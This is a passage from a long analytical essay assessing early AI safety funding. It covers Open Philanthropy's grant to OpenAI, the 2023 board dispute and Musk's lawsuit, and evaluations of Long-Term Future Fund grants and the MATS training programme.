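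Several directors left in early 2023, some because of conflicts of interest, and nobody replaced them. By November the board had six members, three of whom (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked at OpenAI. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them but gave few details. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and within five days the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

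### Verdicts from 2023 and 2024

Karnofsky defended the grant in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in January 2023. Patel asked him about gifts that might do harm, and Karnofsky accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare for it. But he thought OpenAI had done good things and set useful precedents, and that it cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He added that much of the grant had paid for a part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he thought this had been worthwhile.

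The published transcript is garbled where Karnofsky ranks the grant among Open Philanthropy's others, so his overall verdict is unclear. He spoke of Sam Bankman-Fried as one of the billionaires who wanted to do good, so the two men probably recorded the conversation earlier than its date suggests, before Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in November 2022. If so, Karnofsky was judging OpenAI before it released ChatGPT.

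In mid-2023, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the grant much more enthusiastically, calling it quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. He argued that the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and had increased its attention to alignment at a low price. Another user objected that even a tiny acceleration of the AI race might outweigh these benefits. The first replied that speeding up the race by 0.001 per cent would be an excellent trade for a 5 per cent greater focus on alignment. His critic thought a speed-up of 0.1 per cent might be too much, but was so unsure that a good argument could have changed his mind.

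Neither of them could measure these percentages, but their exchange shows that they disagreed about how much attention to safety is worth inside a company that is also racing to build the technology. Someone who thinks such attention does little will reject the grant almost regardless of the percentages.

That July OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on alignment, and a third commenter said the grant had apparently paid off. Another pointed out that computing power was growing so fast that the promised amount would soon be a tiny share of the total. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned.

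The mood in the thread changed when the board removed Altman. One commenter described a sense of doom and saw a substantial chance that the decision would prove a major blunder, and a smaller chance that it would prove one of the best ever made. When someone asked which decision this meant, the reply could apply to both the grant and the dismissal. On 18 November, a commenter called it still a good bet, but worried that Altman would either start a less careful laboratory or return and remove the directors who cared about safety. Altman returned four days later, and most of those directors left the board.

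A 2024 post on LessWrong argued that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of more powerful products, and that anyone should have expected this of an organisation with so much money to gain. It called for objective third parties to review every major decision involving the people responsible for the grant, particularly Karnofsky and Christiano. It also suggested that the same money could have funded an organisation of MIRI's size for about a decade.

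Other readers replied that a bad result did not show that the grant had been an obvious mistake in 2017. Some thought talk of repercussions would discourage the people involved from cooperating, and compared the case to aviation and medicine, where investigators often learn more when they do not assign blame. The critics answered that the head of an organisation can run a blameless review of employees, but nobody has that authority over the people who direct a large private fortune.

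Both sides had a point. An inquiry would need Karnofsky's help, but it would not be very convincing if he or his colleagues ran it. No such inquiry seems to have taken place, at least publicly. Funding OpenAI probably displaced few other grants, since Open Philanthropy had plenty of money left and funded MIRI in the same year. The effect of its money and name on OpenAI matters more.

### The effect of the money

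Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, took part in another forum discussion of the grant and apparently wrote an answer there that put effectively no chance on OpenAI failing to start without it. After consulting Karnofsky and messages from the time, the writer thought OpenAI would most likely have created its for-profit arm and raised money from investors sooner. Other early backers might also have given more.

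The claim about starting up is surely right, since OpenAI had been operating for over a year when the grant arrived. But critics mostly meant that, without the grant, OpenAI might have run short of money before it produced a result impressive enough to attract a large investor, or might have had to accept a worse deal.

One assessment of the $30 million grant compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough. If the grant had been OpenAI's only money, its thirty draws would have given a 26 per cent chance of success. If OpenAI already had $100 million, the grant would have raised its chance from 63 to 73 per cent. If it had the whole $1 billion, the grant would have made almost no difference.

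Moskovitz rejected the comparison. He had seen other machine-learning companies raise money without much trouble when their founders had good professional backgrounds, as OpenAI's did. He had also sat on the board of Vicarious, an AI laboratory that raised several rounds of funding with a good story and small signs of progress. He argued that OpenAI would have needed only to raise another $30 million at some valuation, not to persuade Microsoft to give $1 billion straight away.

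His argument is reasonable, but the court records cast doubt on his suggestion that OpenAI could have drawn on the $1 billion its first backers had promised. Musk was one of the biggest of those backers, and within months of the grant he was threatening to withdraw. Donors other than Open Philanthropy gave more than $60 million, so OpenAI would not have collapsed without the grant, but the second and third instalments probably mattered more than anyone had expected in March 2017. The middle version of the urn, with $100 million of other money, is close to the real figures.

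### The effect on the board

In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to review whether its partnership with OpenAI had concretely changed what OpenAI did, informally each year and more thoroughly after three years. It does not appear to have published the results.

The public has only second-hand accounts. In the discussion with Moskovitz, a defender wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Another user remembered hearing an Open Philanthropy staff member say that the seat had led to good changes, which she could not describe because of a confidentiality agreement. She may well have been right, but if Open Philanthropy cannot discuss the influence it bought, nobody else can learn whether it was worth the money.

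In 2022 someone asked Karnofsky whether OpenAI made its staff sign agreements not to criticise it. He replied that he did not know and had not signed one. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign such agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. Critics thought that Karnofsky, as a former director, should have tried to find out. Because of the agreements, the silence of former staff about OpenAI's conduct before 2024 is not evidence that they approved of it.

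OpenAI made its biggest change of structure in March 2019, while Karnofsky was a director, when it announced a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. According to FindLaw's copy of the ruling, OpenAI then moved all its employees and substantially all of its intellectual property out of the non-profit. Investors and employees could receive more than $250 billion before the non-profit shared in what was left. Months later Microsoft invested its first $1 billion and gained an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year.

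The non-profit's board kept legal control of the new company, and Karnofsky may have helped to secure this. He may also have argued for a lower limit on profits or a weaker position for Microsoft. Outsiders cannot tell whether he did either, but his presence did not stop the non-profit from handing the company nearly everything it had built.

The events of November 2023 showed the limits of the non-profit's remaining control. The directors used their authority to dismiss Altman, but the company had the staff and the money, and Microsoft was ready to hire anyone who left. Toner later said in an interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, so even before the dismissal the directors were not overseeing the company's most important product.

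Some defenders think the plan was sound but the directors carried it out badly. The directors explained their decision to hardly anyone, and prediction markets suggested for a while that Altman might not return. If he hadn't, the grant might now be famous for letting a safety-minded board stop the head of a leading AI company. Judging the grant only by those five days would be outcome bias. But a board that can win only if it makes no mistakes is in a weak position, and OpenAI's staff had a great deal of money at stake in Altman's return.

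Another defender thought the real error was losing the board seats. Open Philanthropy had treated a seat on OpenAI's board as worth $30 million, yet its allies do not seem to have tried hard to fill the vacancies in 2023. If three more directors like Toner had joined that spring, Altman might have found it harder to change the board's membership afterwards, though they would not have solved the problem of the staff.

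The OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, has since appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. He will also attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He is one of the two advisers named in Open Philanthropy's disclosures, but his appointment is hard to credit to the grant, because his research and his work for the US government are reason enough for it.

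### The effect of the endorsement

Open Philanthropy had once worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement. Its $30 million grant to OpenAI was bound to look like one too. The grant signaled to young people who trusted Open Philanthropy that a career at OpenAI was a respectable way to reduce the risks of AI.

The commenter who called it Open Philanthropy's best grant also thought this was its most serious possible harm. He thought the staff whom effective altruism had brought to OpenAI mattered much more than the $30 million. He guessed that their work had brought powerful AI six months to three years closer, which he admitted was more than most people he spoke to believed. He still thought it was good that they had gone, because they had gained influence and done safety research. He did not think the grant was the reason most of them worked there.

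The last point is important and can be at least partly checked. Dario Amodei, who led much of the work on OpenAI's early language models, joined in 2016. Both he and Christiano were there before the grant, and their presence helped attract Open Philanthropy, so in their case the staff's endorsement influenced the funder. A proper test would be to ask the safety-minded people who joined between 2017 and 2020 whether they knew about the grant and where else they had considered working. Nobody seems to have done this.

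The endorsement may also have protected OpenAI from criticism. Critics in 2024 complained that OpenAI had used its link with Open Philanthropy to look more careful than it was. Moskovitz recalled that Altman had not been desperate for money and had just invited Open Philanthropy to join. He explained the offer of a board seat by saying that young companies usually offer seats to their major funders and want to be on good terms with them. Open Philanthropy gave a slightly different account in 2017, writing that OpenAI first asked for money for safety research and that Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement.

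Altman probably benefited from good relations with people who worried about AI in 2017, when many of the best recruits were among them. By 2023 he could manage without those relations. Several of the most committed people had left for Anthropic, and the dispute over his dismissal drove others away.

### The effect on the speed of AI development

Critics' main charge is that the grant made AI arrive sooner, but even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Moskovitz hoped the grant had slowed AI development and doubted that it had sped it up. With less money from donors, OpenAI would have turned earlier to investors, who would have pushed it to build products.

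The court records partly support this. Brockman and Sutskever already wanted a for-profit company in November 2017, and Altman was describing a commercial venture to Microsoft by March 2018. A shortage of money would probably have brought these plans forward. But in early 2018 OpenAI had not yet built a notable language model, so investors might have offered much less than Microsoft did in 2019. OpenAI could then have grown more slowly for years.

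On either account, the $30 million itself probably sped up the whole field by a few months at most. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI by early 2023, and Google had more computing power and had invented the kind of neural network on which ChatGPT depends. The gift could have had a larger effect if the endorsement brought OpenAI several researchers it could not have replaced, or it could have slowed the field if Karnofsky persuaded his fellow directors to be cautious.

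If faster development adds even slightly to the risk of human extinction, an acceleration of even a few months would be a bad result for a grant meant to reduce that risk. Open Philanthropy has never described the safety gains that might offset it. On the public evidence, it seems fairer to call the grant a sensible attempt to gain influence that achieved much less than Open Philanthropy hoped than to call it either the funder's best grant or a disaster.

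Musk co-founded OpenAI and at his peak gave $20 million a year to the organisation, which spent about $32 million in 2017. It is quite possible that OpenAI would not have started without him, or would have started with less talent. He deserves more of the credit or blame for its creation than any other donor, depending on whether it was good or bad for the world.

### Musk's repudiation and lawsuit

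Musk came to regard his gifts as stolen. In September 2020, the month of his last payment, he publicly complained that Microsoft had in effect captured OpenAI. He started a competing company, xAI, in 2023, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, saying they had broken the terms of his gifts.

Musk's evidence included Brockman's private notes from November 2017. Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because that would be a lie if they set up a company three months later. He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him. In spring 2018, a Microsoft executive wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded open research so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

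OpenAI had evidence too. Altman sent Musk the proposed terms of the new company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, though he asked OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in the company. The record contains no sign that Altman told him how high the limit on profits was, or that nearly all the non-profit's assets would move to the company.

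The first legal question was whether a donor can enforce the purpose of a gift. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers indicated she would be inclined to stop the company from leaving the non-profit's control if Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, doubted that the donations had created one. She said that a donor without a binding contract has no more control than a parent has over a grown child's choice of career.

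In January 2026 the judge let the case go to trial. She found that donors can have standing to sue in California, and cited a case in which a foundation had paid for a professorship in heart surgery at a Los Angeles medical school. The gift came with conditions and named other medical schools that would get the money if the first did not meet them. When the university did not appoint a qualified surgeon, the courts allowed the foundation to sue. Musk, by contrast, had only emails and conversations to show what he had intended, and he had given through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds that legally owned the money once he paid it in.

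The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended without a ruling on the merits. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the court dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026. The nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. Musk had asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's latest restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

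The deadlines for Musk's claims required any harm to have occurred in August 2021 or later, with later cutoffs for some claims. Musk said he had understood what was happening only in 2023, which was hard to reconcile with his public complaint in 2020. He promised to appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal by xAI to the same higher court in a separate dispute over trade secrets.

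OpenAI's lawyer called Musk's suit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk certainly had a commercial motive, and in 2018 he had wanted to control OpenAI himself, but his complaint could still be correct. Even a victory would have provided little evidence about whether his gifts made AI safer, because he mainly objected that OpenAI had become closed and profitable. Open Philanthropy thought in 2017 that some secrecy might prove necessary for safety, so the two donors could be disappointed in OpenAI for nearly opposite reasons.

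Future donors can learn that a gift of general support leaves the recipient free to change, and that friendly emails about its mission are a poor substitute for written conditions. Musk might have won his lawsuit if he had specified in 2016 what should happen to his money if OpenAI became a business, and had sued as soon as it did.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

The early gifts had a financial result that no donor seems to have planned. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, and under the October 2025 settlement the non-profit kept control and received a large share of the company.

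At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) cites a New York Times report that this makes the foundation the largest charity in the United States. On paper, it holds more than $1,200 for each dollar that donors gave.

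No other gift described here has had a financial return close to this one. FHI had nothing left of James Martin's money when it closed, and MIRI has always depended on continued fundraising. If the OpenAI Foundation spends even a tenth of its holdings well, it could achieve more than everything the early AI safety donors funded directly.

It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, which is about one four-thousandth of its wealth, though more than Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI. The slow start is understandable, because it was in effect a new organisation that year and shares in a private company may be hard to sell. Its stated aims are much broader than AI safety and include scientific discovery and support for civil society, so a donor who gave in 2017 to reduce the risk of extinction may end up having funded a large medical research charity instead.

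A deeper problem with counting the stake as a success is that the foundation is supposed to restrain OpenAI when safety requires it, but nearly all the foundation's wealth depends on the company's share price. If its directors delayed a dangerous but profitable product, they would reduce the foundation's endowment, possibly by billions of dollars. Before 2019 the board would have given up much less by being careful.

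The gifts do not account for the whole sum either. Microsoft and other investors paid for the computers, and employees did the work, some of whom have profited greatly. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* puts Brockman's stake at nearly $30 billion, more than a sixth of the charity's. Altman took no equity and now says he regrets it. The donors created, early on, a charity with a legal claim on everything that followed. That claim would have been worth far less if two state officials had not defended it in 2025.

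One critic of the restructuring called the settlement much better than the December 2024 plan, under which the non-profit would have lost its power. But he thought it was in some sense a catastrophe compared with what the founders promised in 2015, when the technology was to belong to a charity.

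## Small grants to individuals and training programmes, 2018 to 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund gave researchers, students and organisers a few tens of thousands of dollars each, while OpenAI was receiving $10 million a year from Open Philanthropy. An evaluator later reviewed many of the fund's small grants individually.

### The fund and its managers

The fund pooled money from donors who wanted to protect humanity's long-term future. A few managers recommended grants, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that ran the fund, had to approve them. Under its first manager, Nick Beckstead, the fund mostly supported established organisations and said little about why it chose them. In July 2018 it gave MIRI $488,994. A new team took over that autumn, gave smaller sums to more people and published its reasons. The team included Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, and Helen Toner,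 who later sat on OpenAI's board.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants worth $875,150. The managers had already taken applications for a month when they received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 and reopened the round for two weeks. One donor may therefore have made many of these grants possible.

Some managers explained their recommendations in much more detail than others. Habryka often wrote several paragraphs, including his doubts. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 for each of three independent researchers, mainly because he found their ideas promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to them. He had founded a software company with one of the three. Habryka lived in the same house as another grantee, and he was technically an employee of the Center for Applied Rationality, which received the largest grant, $150,000. The managers disclosed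 these ties, which would have been hard to avoid in such a small field, but outsiders can't easily check judgments that depend on private conversations.

One forum user argued at the time that neither individual donors nor large funders would have found 20 of the 23 grants the managers had recommended. The exceptions were the grants to MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality and Ought, a research non-profit. The fund's records give some reason to doubt this. In April and August 2019 the managers recommended five grants that the fund never paid, and four of those applicants got money elsewhere. These applicants are not a fair sample, because some withdrew after finding another funder. In the clearest case, though, CEA declined a $20,000 grant as outside the fund's scope, and a private donor who knew of the application paid instead.

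### Sempere's review

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (June 2021) reviewed the grants of November 2018 and April 2019, when every grantee had had about two years to produce something. Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting software and was a grantee in both rounds, had suggested the review.

Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He contacted few of them, partly to save time and partly to see how much he could learn without asking. He then judged whether each grant had achieved the purpose stated in the managers' published reasons, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

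| Result | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $47,983 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,941 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48 per cent) did at least as well as expected. If all six unclear grants did too, the share would be 74 per cent. Sempere wrote of a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, which is closer to the successful grants' share of the money, 41 per cent, than to their share of the number of grants. The unclear grants were the largest on average, so his review is least informative about the biggest sums.

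He did not give results for each manager, so what he published does not show whether Habryka's long explanations went with better grants than Zhu's short ones. He did give some impressions of different types of grant. People who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to perform much better than those who had not. Conferences and workshops generally took place as planned. Individuals did better than organisations, although there were few organisations to compare.

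Researchers with a clear plan also tended to do well. Sempere warned that he might be calling plans vague because they had failed, and he had seen only the managers' summaries of the applications. The finding about past work is more convincing, because someone can check a track record without knowing how the project ended. A reader of his full review agreed with it and found few of the individual verdicts surprising.

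### What he withheld

The full review covers each grantee separately. Sempere showed it to some of the fund's managers but published only two entries. He thought public criticism would hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and that his quick judgments might be wrong. He asked forum users whether he should publish more. One worried that public verdicts would discourage people from applying for grants. Another suggested letting grantees veto publication. At least one grantee was happy for him to publish their entry.

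They also discussed what to conclude when a search finds no results from a grant. One user gave the example of a grant for a book that never appeared. The writer might have failed, but might also have fallen ill or taken a better job, so the user thought a reviewer should report only that the outcome is unclear. Sempere replied that a lack of visible results is still evidence of failure. If half of all projects succeed, and 80 per cent of the successes but only 20 per cent of the failures leave visible results, then only one in five of the projects without visible results is a success.

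Both were right, since a reviewer can suspect that most silent projects failed without accusing any particular one. Sempere initially assumed that the silent grantees had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere's caution makes the review hard to use, because readers cannot tell what he counted as a failure. They also have no similar figures for other funders. One commenter asked whether "expectations" meant the managers' or his own. Readers also disagreed about whether the results were good. Sempere found the success rate disappointing at first, then thought it might be about right for hits-based giving. One reader thought so many successes showed that the fund had taken too little risk. Another left out the unclear grants and saw that the rest were split almost equally between better than expected,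 as expected and worse than expected. That split suggests the managers had realistic expectations, but it is not evidence that the grants were valuable.

The most serious objection was that Sempere's top category had no upper limit, so a grant that did slightly better than planned counted the same as one that transformed the field. His figures would be consistent with a single grant having done 99 per cent of the good. One commenter proposed a separate category for extreme successes and suggested that it might include Roam, a note-taking program that received $10,000 in August 2019, after the period Sempere covered. Roam became fashionable in 2020 and attracted investors, but rivals soon copied its main features, and it is hard to see how it made AI much safer.

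Sempere agreed that ignoring the total value of the grants was a weakness. But he did not think that failures should make anyone more optimistic about a risk-taking fund. Most projects can do a little good or a lot, so a fund that is good at finding great successes should also produce plenty of moderate ones. This seems right for research and training, though it might not apply to a company that either finds customers or closes.

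The head of the organisation that ran the fund welcomed the review and considered paying for more reviews. He suggested $2,000 for any evaluation that forum users rated highly, whatever its conclusions, though he saw that people might game such a scheme.

### Four grantees

The managers' reasons make it possible to compare later results with what they hoped for in 2019.

Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety. Habryka thought Miles was the only person in the field who had worked hard to get good at making videos. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views on his own channel at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected.

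He noted that Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters, which reduced the fund's Shapley value. This value is the fund's share of the credit, calculated by averaging what it adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. He thought the videos were cheap even at 30 cents a view.

View counts are a poor measure of this grant, because Habryka had praised Miles for caring more about getting future researchers interested than about attracting a large audience. Sempere recognised that the result depended on whether viewers became researchers or donors, which nobody seems to have checked. Miles has continued to explain AI safety to the public, and it is quite plausible that a few of his viewers changed careers, which would be enough to justify the $39,000.

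Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student, received $30,000 so he could spend less time teaching. He was working on impact measures, ways to stop a machine from changing the world more than its task requires. Habryka doubted that this research would help with the central problems of alignment, and he relied on the judgment of other researchers who liked it. He recommended the grant because he admired how Turner worked. Turner had taught himself the mathematics in public, asked for criticism early and quickly produced original ideas.

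Habryka's judgment of Turner has held up well. Turner finished his doctorate, did research at CHAI and joined Google DeepMind. Impact measures have not become a standard safety method, and Turner moved on to other problems, including how to steer language models by changing their internal activity. He would probably have stayed in the field without the grant, since he was already collaborating with DeepMind's safety team, but he might have made slower progress.

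Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for Kocherga, a Moscow meeting place for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Habryka hoped it would connect talented Russians with researchers elsewhere, although he knew of no major ideas or unusually talented people it had produced. Matyuhin later told Sempere that the grant had kept Kocherga running until 2020, when it began to cover its own costs. But the Long-Term Future Fund had described Kocherga in 2019 as already self-sustaining, so it is unclear how much it needed the money.

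Sempere judged the grant to be as successful as expected, but admitted that the case for Kocherga had hardly changed in three years. This is a generous standard, because although the centre survived, the evidence does not show the stronger connection with foreign researchers that Habryka wanted.

The evidence for AI Safety Camp is better. Its organisers put people who want to enter the field into teams to work on small research projects. The fund gave it $25,000 in April 2019, although Habryka was unsure whether earlier camps had achieved much. He also worried that personal conflicts might drive good people away, and that a poor camp could do lasting damage if it became Europe's main centre for alignment research.

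According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), the camp received another $41,000 that summer for its fourth edition. By then the organisers credited the earlier camps with two conference papers and about ten blog posts, and with helping several people enter the field sooner.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* followed the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. It examined who had done more safety research afterwards and whether they would have succeeded without the camp, and concluded that 5 to 10 per cent of participants plausibly became researchers because of it. The fourth camp planned for 25 to 30 participants, so if the $41,000 covered its costs, each new researcher cost roughly $14,000 to $33,000. AI Safety Camp has quoted a similar range, $12,000 to $30,000, from the assessment. Neither range includes participants' time, which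 the organisers considered one of the main resources the camp used.

This is stronger evidence than a count of papers, but Arb is not fully independent. The camp paid for the work, both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and the current organisers commented on a draft. The fund's managers had also recommended one director, Misha Yagudin, for a grant in 2019. Sam Holton and Yagudin disclosed the links to the camp and described Holton's investigation as independent. Despite the favourable assessment, the camp later nearly closed for lack of money while 130 people were working on its projects.

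Habryka guessed in August 2019 that the new round was about 25 per cent less cost-effective than April's. Grantors rarely rank their own grants so openly. Sempere's review stops at April, and there seems to be no similar review of the August grants to show whether Habryka was right. According to a notice beside the forum post *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the fund is closing and a new Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff will replace it.

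### The first grant behind MATS

MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) trains people for AI safety research by pairing them with experienced mentors. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger presents it as an early bet that became far more important than it first looked. He writes that his organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, gave the future programme its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The first group had five members and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several groups of around 100 people each year and admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants.

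Berger's account makes the link between the grant and MATS look more direct than it was. He appears to mean the grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, which matches the amount and the year. Its stated purpose was to educate students about global catastrophic risks. Two Stanford academics who taught a course on preventing human extinction planned to spend the money on student research and a speaker series. The notice does not mention MATS or AI safety, and the first MATS group did not start until the winter of 2021–22.

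| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Stanford University | $250,000 | Education about global catastrophic risks |
| Apparently January 2021 | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | $1,500,000 | More of the same, with fellowships and career help |
| March 2021 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $210,000 | Summer fellowships for the Stanford group |
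| November 2021 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $195,000 | First MATS programme |
| April 2022 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,008,127 | Second MATS group |

Open Philanthropy linked the $1.5 million to its 2019 support for Stanford. Its later notice is the first in this chain to mention MATS. The other two entries come from the Longterm Wiki pages *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* and *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)*, which copy Open Philanthropy's descriptions.

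Open Philanthropy had therefore committed about $2.2 million to this chain of projects by the time the first MATS group met. Much of that money paid for other things, but the first $250,000 would probably have achieved nothing without the later grants. That first grant may still have mattered a great deal, because it helped to give the students the organisation and contacts they needed before they could run a research programme.

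### What MATS alumni do, and what they might have done

Berger writes that over 80 per cent of MATS alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. He attributes the figure to MATS, which has an obvious interest in a high number. MATS has reported 80 per cent for those who finished before 2025 and, in a later announcement, about 80 per cent for all 446 fellows. It did not specify full-time work in either case.

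The most detailed published evidence is an older survey, which MATS ran in 2024 among people from its first four programmes. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 per cent. Of those who replied, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI, and 29 per cent were doing independent research. MATS counted both groups, 78 per cent in total, as working on alignment.

Judging by the replies, there were about 157 alumni. The true share would be about 36 per cent if no non-respondents worked on alignment, and about 90 per cent if all of them did. The real figure is probably much nearer the top of that range, but people with good news are more likely to answer, and "independent research" can describe either a productive career or a gap between jobs. MATS said it was also tracing each person's employment from public sources. The newer figure may come from that work,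 which would make it more reliable.

In its analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 replies, MATS warned that respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and it treated the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect. People who praised MATS often credited it with improving their skills, but they also mentioned a stronger CV, professional contacts and references from mentors. If employers have a fixed number of safety jobs, a stronger CV may only change who gets them.

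It is also unclear how many alumni were already on their way into the field. The MATS percentage has no baseline, whereas one AI safety course recorded that 18 of the 342 people it accepted were already working on the subject. People who can win one of these places usually have other options. In the 2024 survey, 20 per cent of respondents had doctorates, and 30 per cent would have come without a stipend, which suggests that they were already committed.

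Ryan Kidd, who leads MATS, doubts that those options were good. He wrote, when MATS accepted about 15 per cent of applicants, that many capable people it rejected could find nothing better. He thought most alumni would otherwise have applied for a small grant, moved to a research centre and hoped that a mentor would answer their emails. He agreed that an independent analysis would be better than an internal one.

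Some alumni's accounts support him. A MATS announcement quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, as saying that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without the programme. Hobbhahn now mentors for MATS, so he has reason to favour it, but as a founder he is in a good position to judge how his company began. In the survey, 78 per cent of respondents said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "possibly" expresses little confidence and the most common publication was a LessWrong post.

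A few respondents reported drawbacks. One would probably not have gone into technical research otherwise and was unsure whether the change was for the better. Another came away feeling out of place in the field. Three alumni said they were working on making AI more capable. MATS describes two of them as working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Someone who thinks the leading AI companies are making the world more dangerous might also discount alumni on those companies' safety teams, whom MATS counts as successes.

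Comparing admitted applicants with rejected ones could give a much better estimate. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 MATS programme, and mentors ranked the strongest before making around 120 offers. Applicants just below the cut-off must have been very similar to those just above it. If 80 per cent of those just above it worked in AI safety three years later, and 60 per cent of those just below it did too, MATS would deserve credit for about 20 AI safety careers per 100 people admitted near the cut-off. No such comparison seems to have been published for earlier years.

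Berger discloses in a footnote that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025, three months before he published his letter. MATS had grown large well before she arrived, and the figures came from MATS, so the tie casts little doubt on the basic facts, though it could have affected his choice of example. He was also describing his own organisation's record, in a letter that invited people to apply for jobs there.

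### A whole portfolio and one success

Sempere's rough review is much better evidence than Berger's letter for judging how often small grants work. Sempere began with a fixed list of grants and counted the disappointments. Berger chose MATS because it had grown, so his letter is vulnerable to survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members that lasted or became known. Open Philanthropy funded other student projects in those years, and one success doesn't show how many of them failed.

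His review is much worse at measuring how valuable the successes were. A fund with 22 failures and one programme like MATS would score 4 per cent on his scale, yet it might have done far more good than a fund whose 23 projects all met modest expectations. The same problem limits what his table can show about which kinds of grant to make.

He may also have reviewed the grants too soon. By June 2021, Open Philanthropy's Stanford grant had led to a course, some student research and a successor grant, but the first MATS group was still months away. If he had reviewed that grant then, he would probably have rated it as successful as expected. Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees may likewise have done their most useful work since 2021, and nobody appears to have repeated the review.

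## How far can these verdicts be trusted?

Sempere had a complete list of grants and still could not say how much good they had done. Most people who have judged the early gifts had no such list. They already knew which organisations had become famous, and many had given or received the money. Psychologists have measured some of the errors this can cause, and Open Philanthropy has checked some of its own forecasts.

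### Knowing how things turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as having been more likely after learning that it happened. For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how probable each of several endings had been. He told some groups that a particular ending had happened, which was not always true. People rated an ending as more probable if they believed it had happened, and they changed their minds about which details of the account mattered. In a second experiment, people overestimated what they would have known without hearing the ending, and in a third, what other people had known.

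Hindsight bias can be sizeable, though people can correct for some of it. In a more recent experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who had learned an outcome rated it about 59 per cent likely on average. When asked to judge as someone who did not know the outcome, they gave about 49 per cent. Memory is a separate problem. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that people called an outcome less foreseeable and less inevitable once they had learned it, the opposite of the usual bias, but still misremembered their own expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been.

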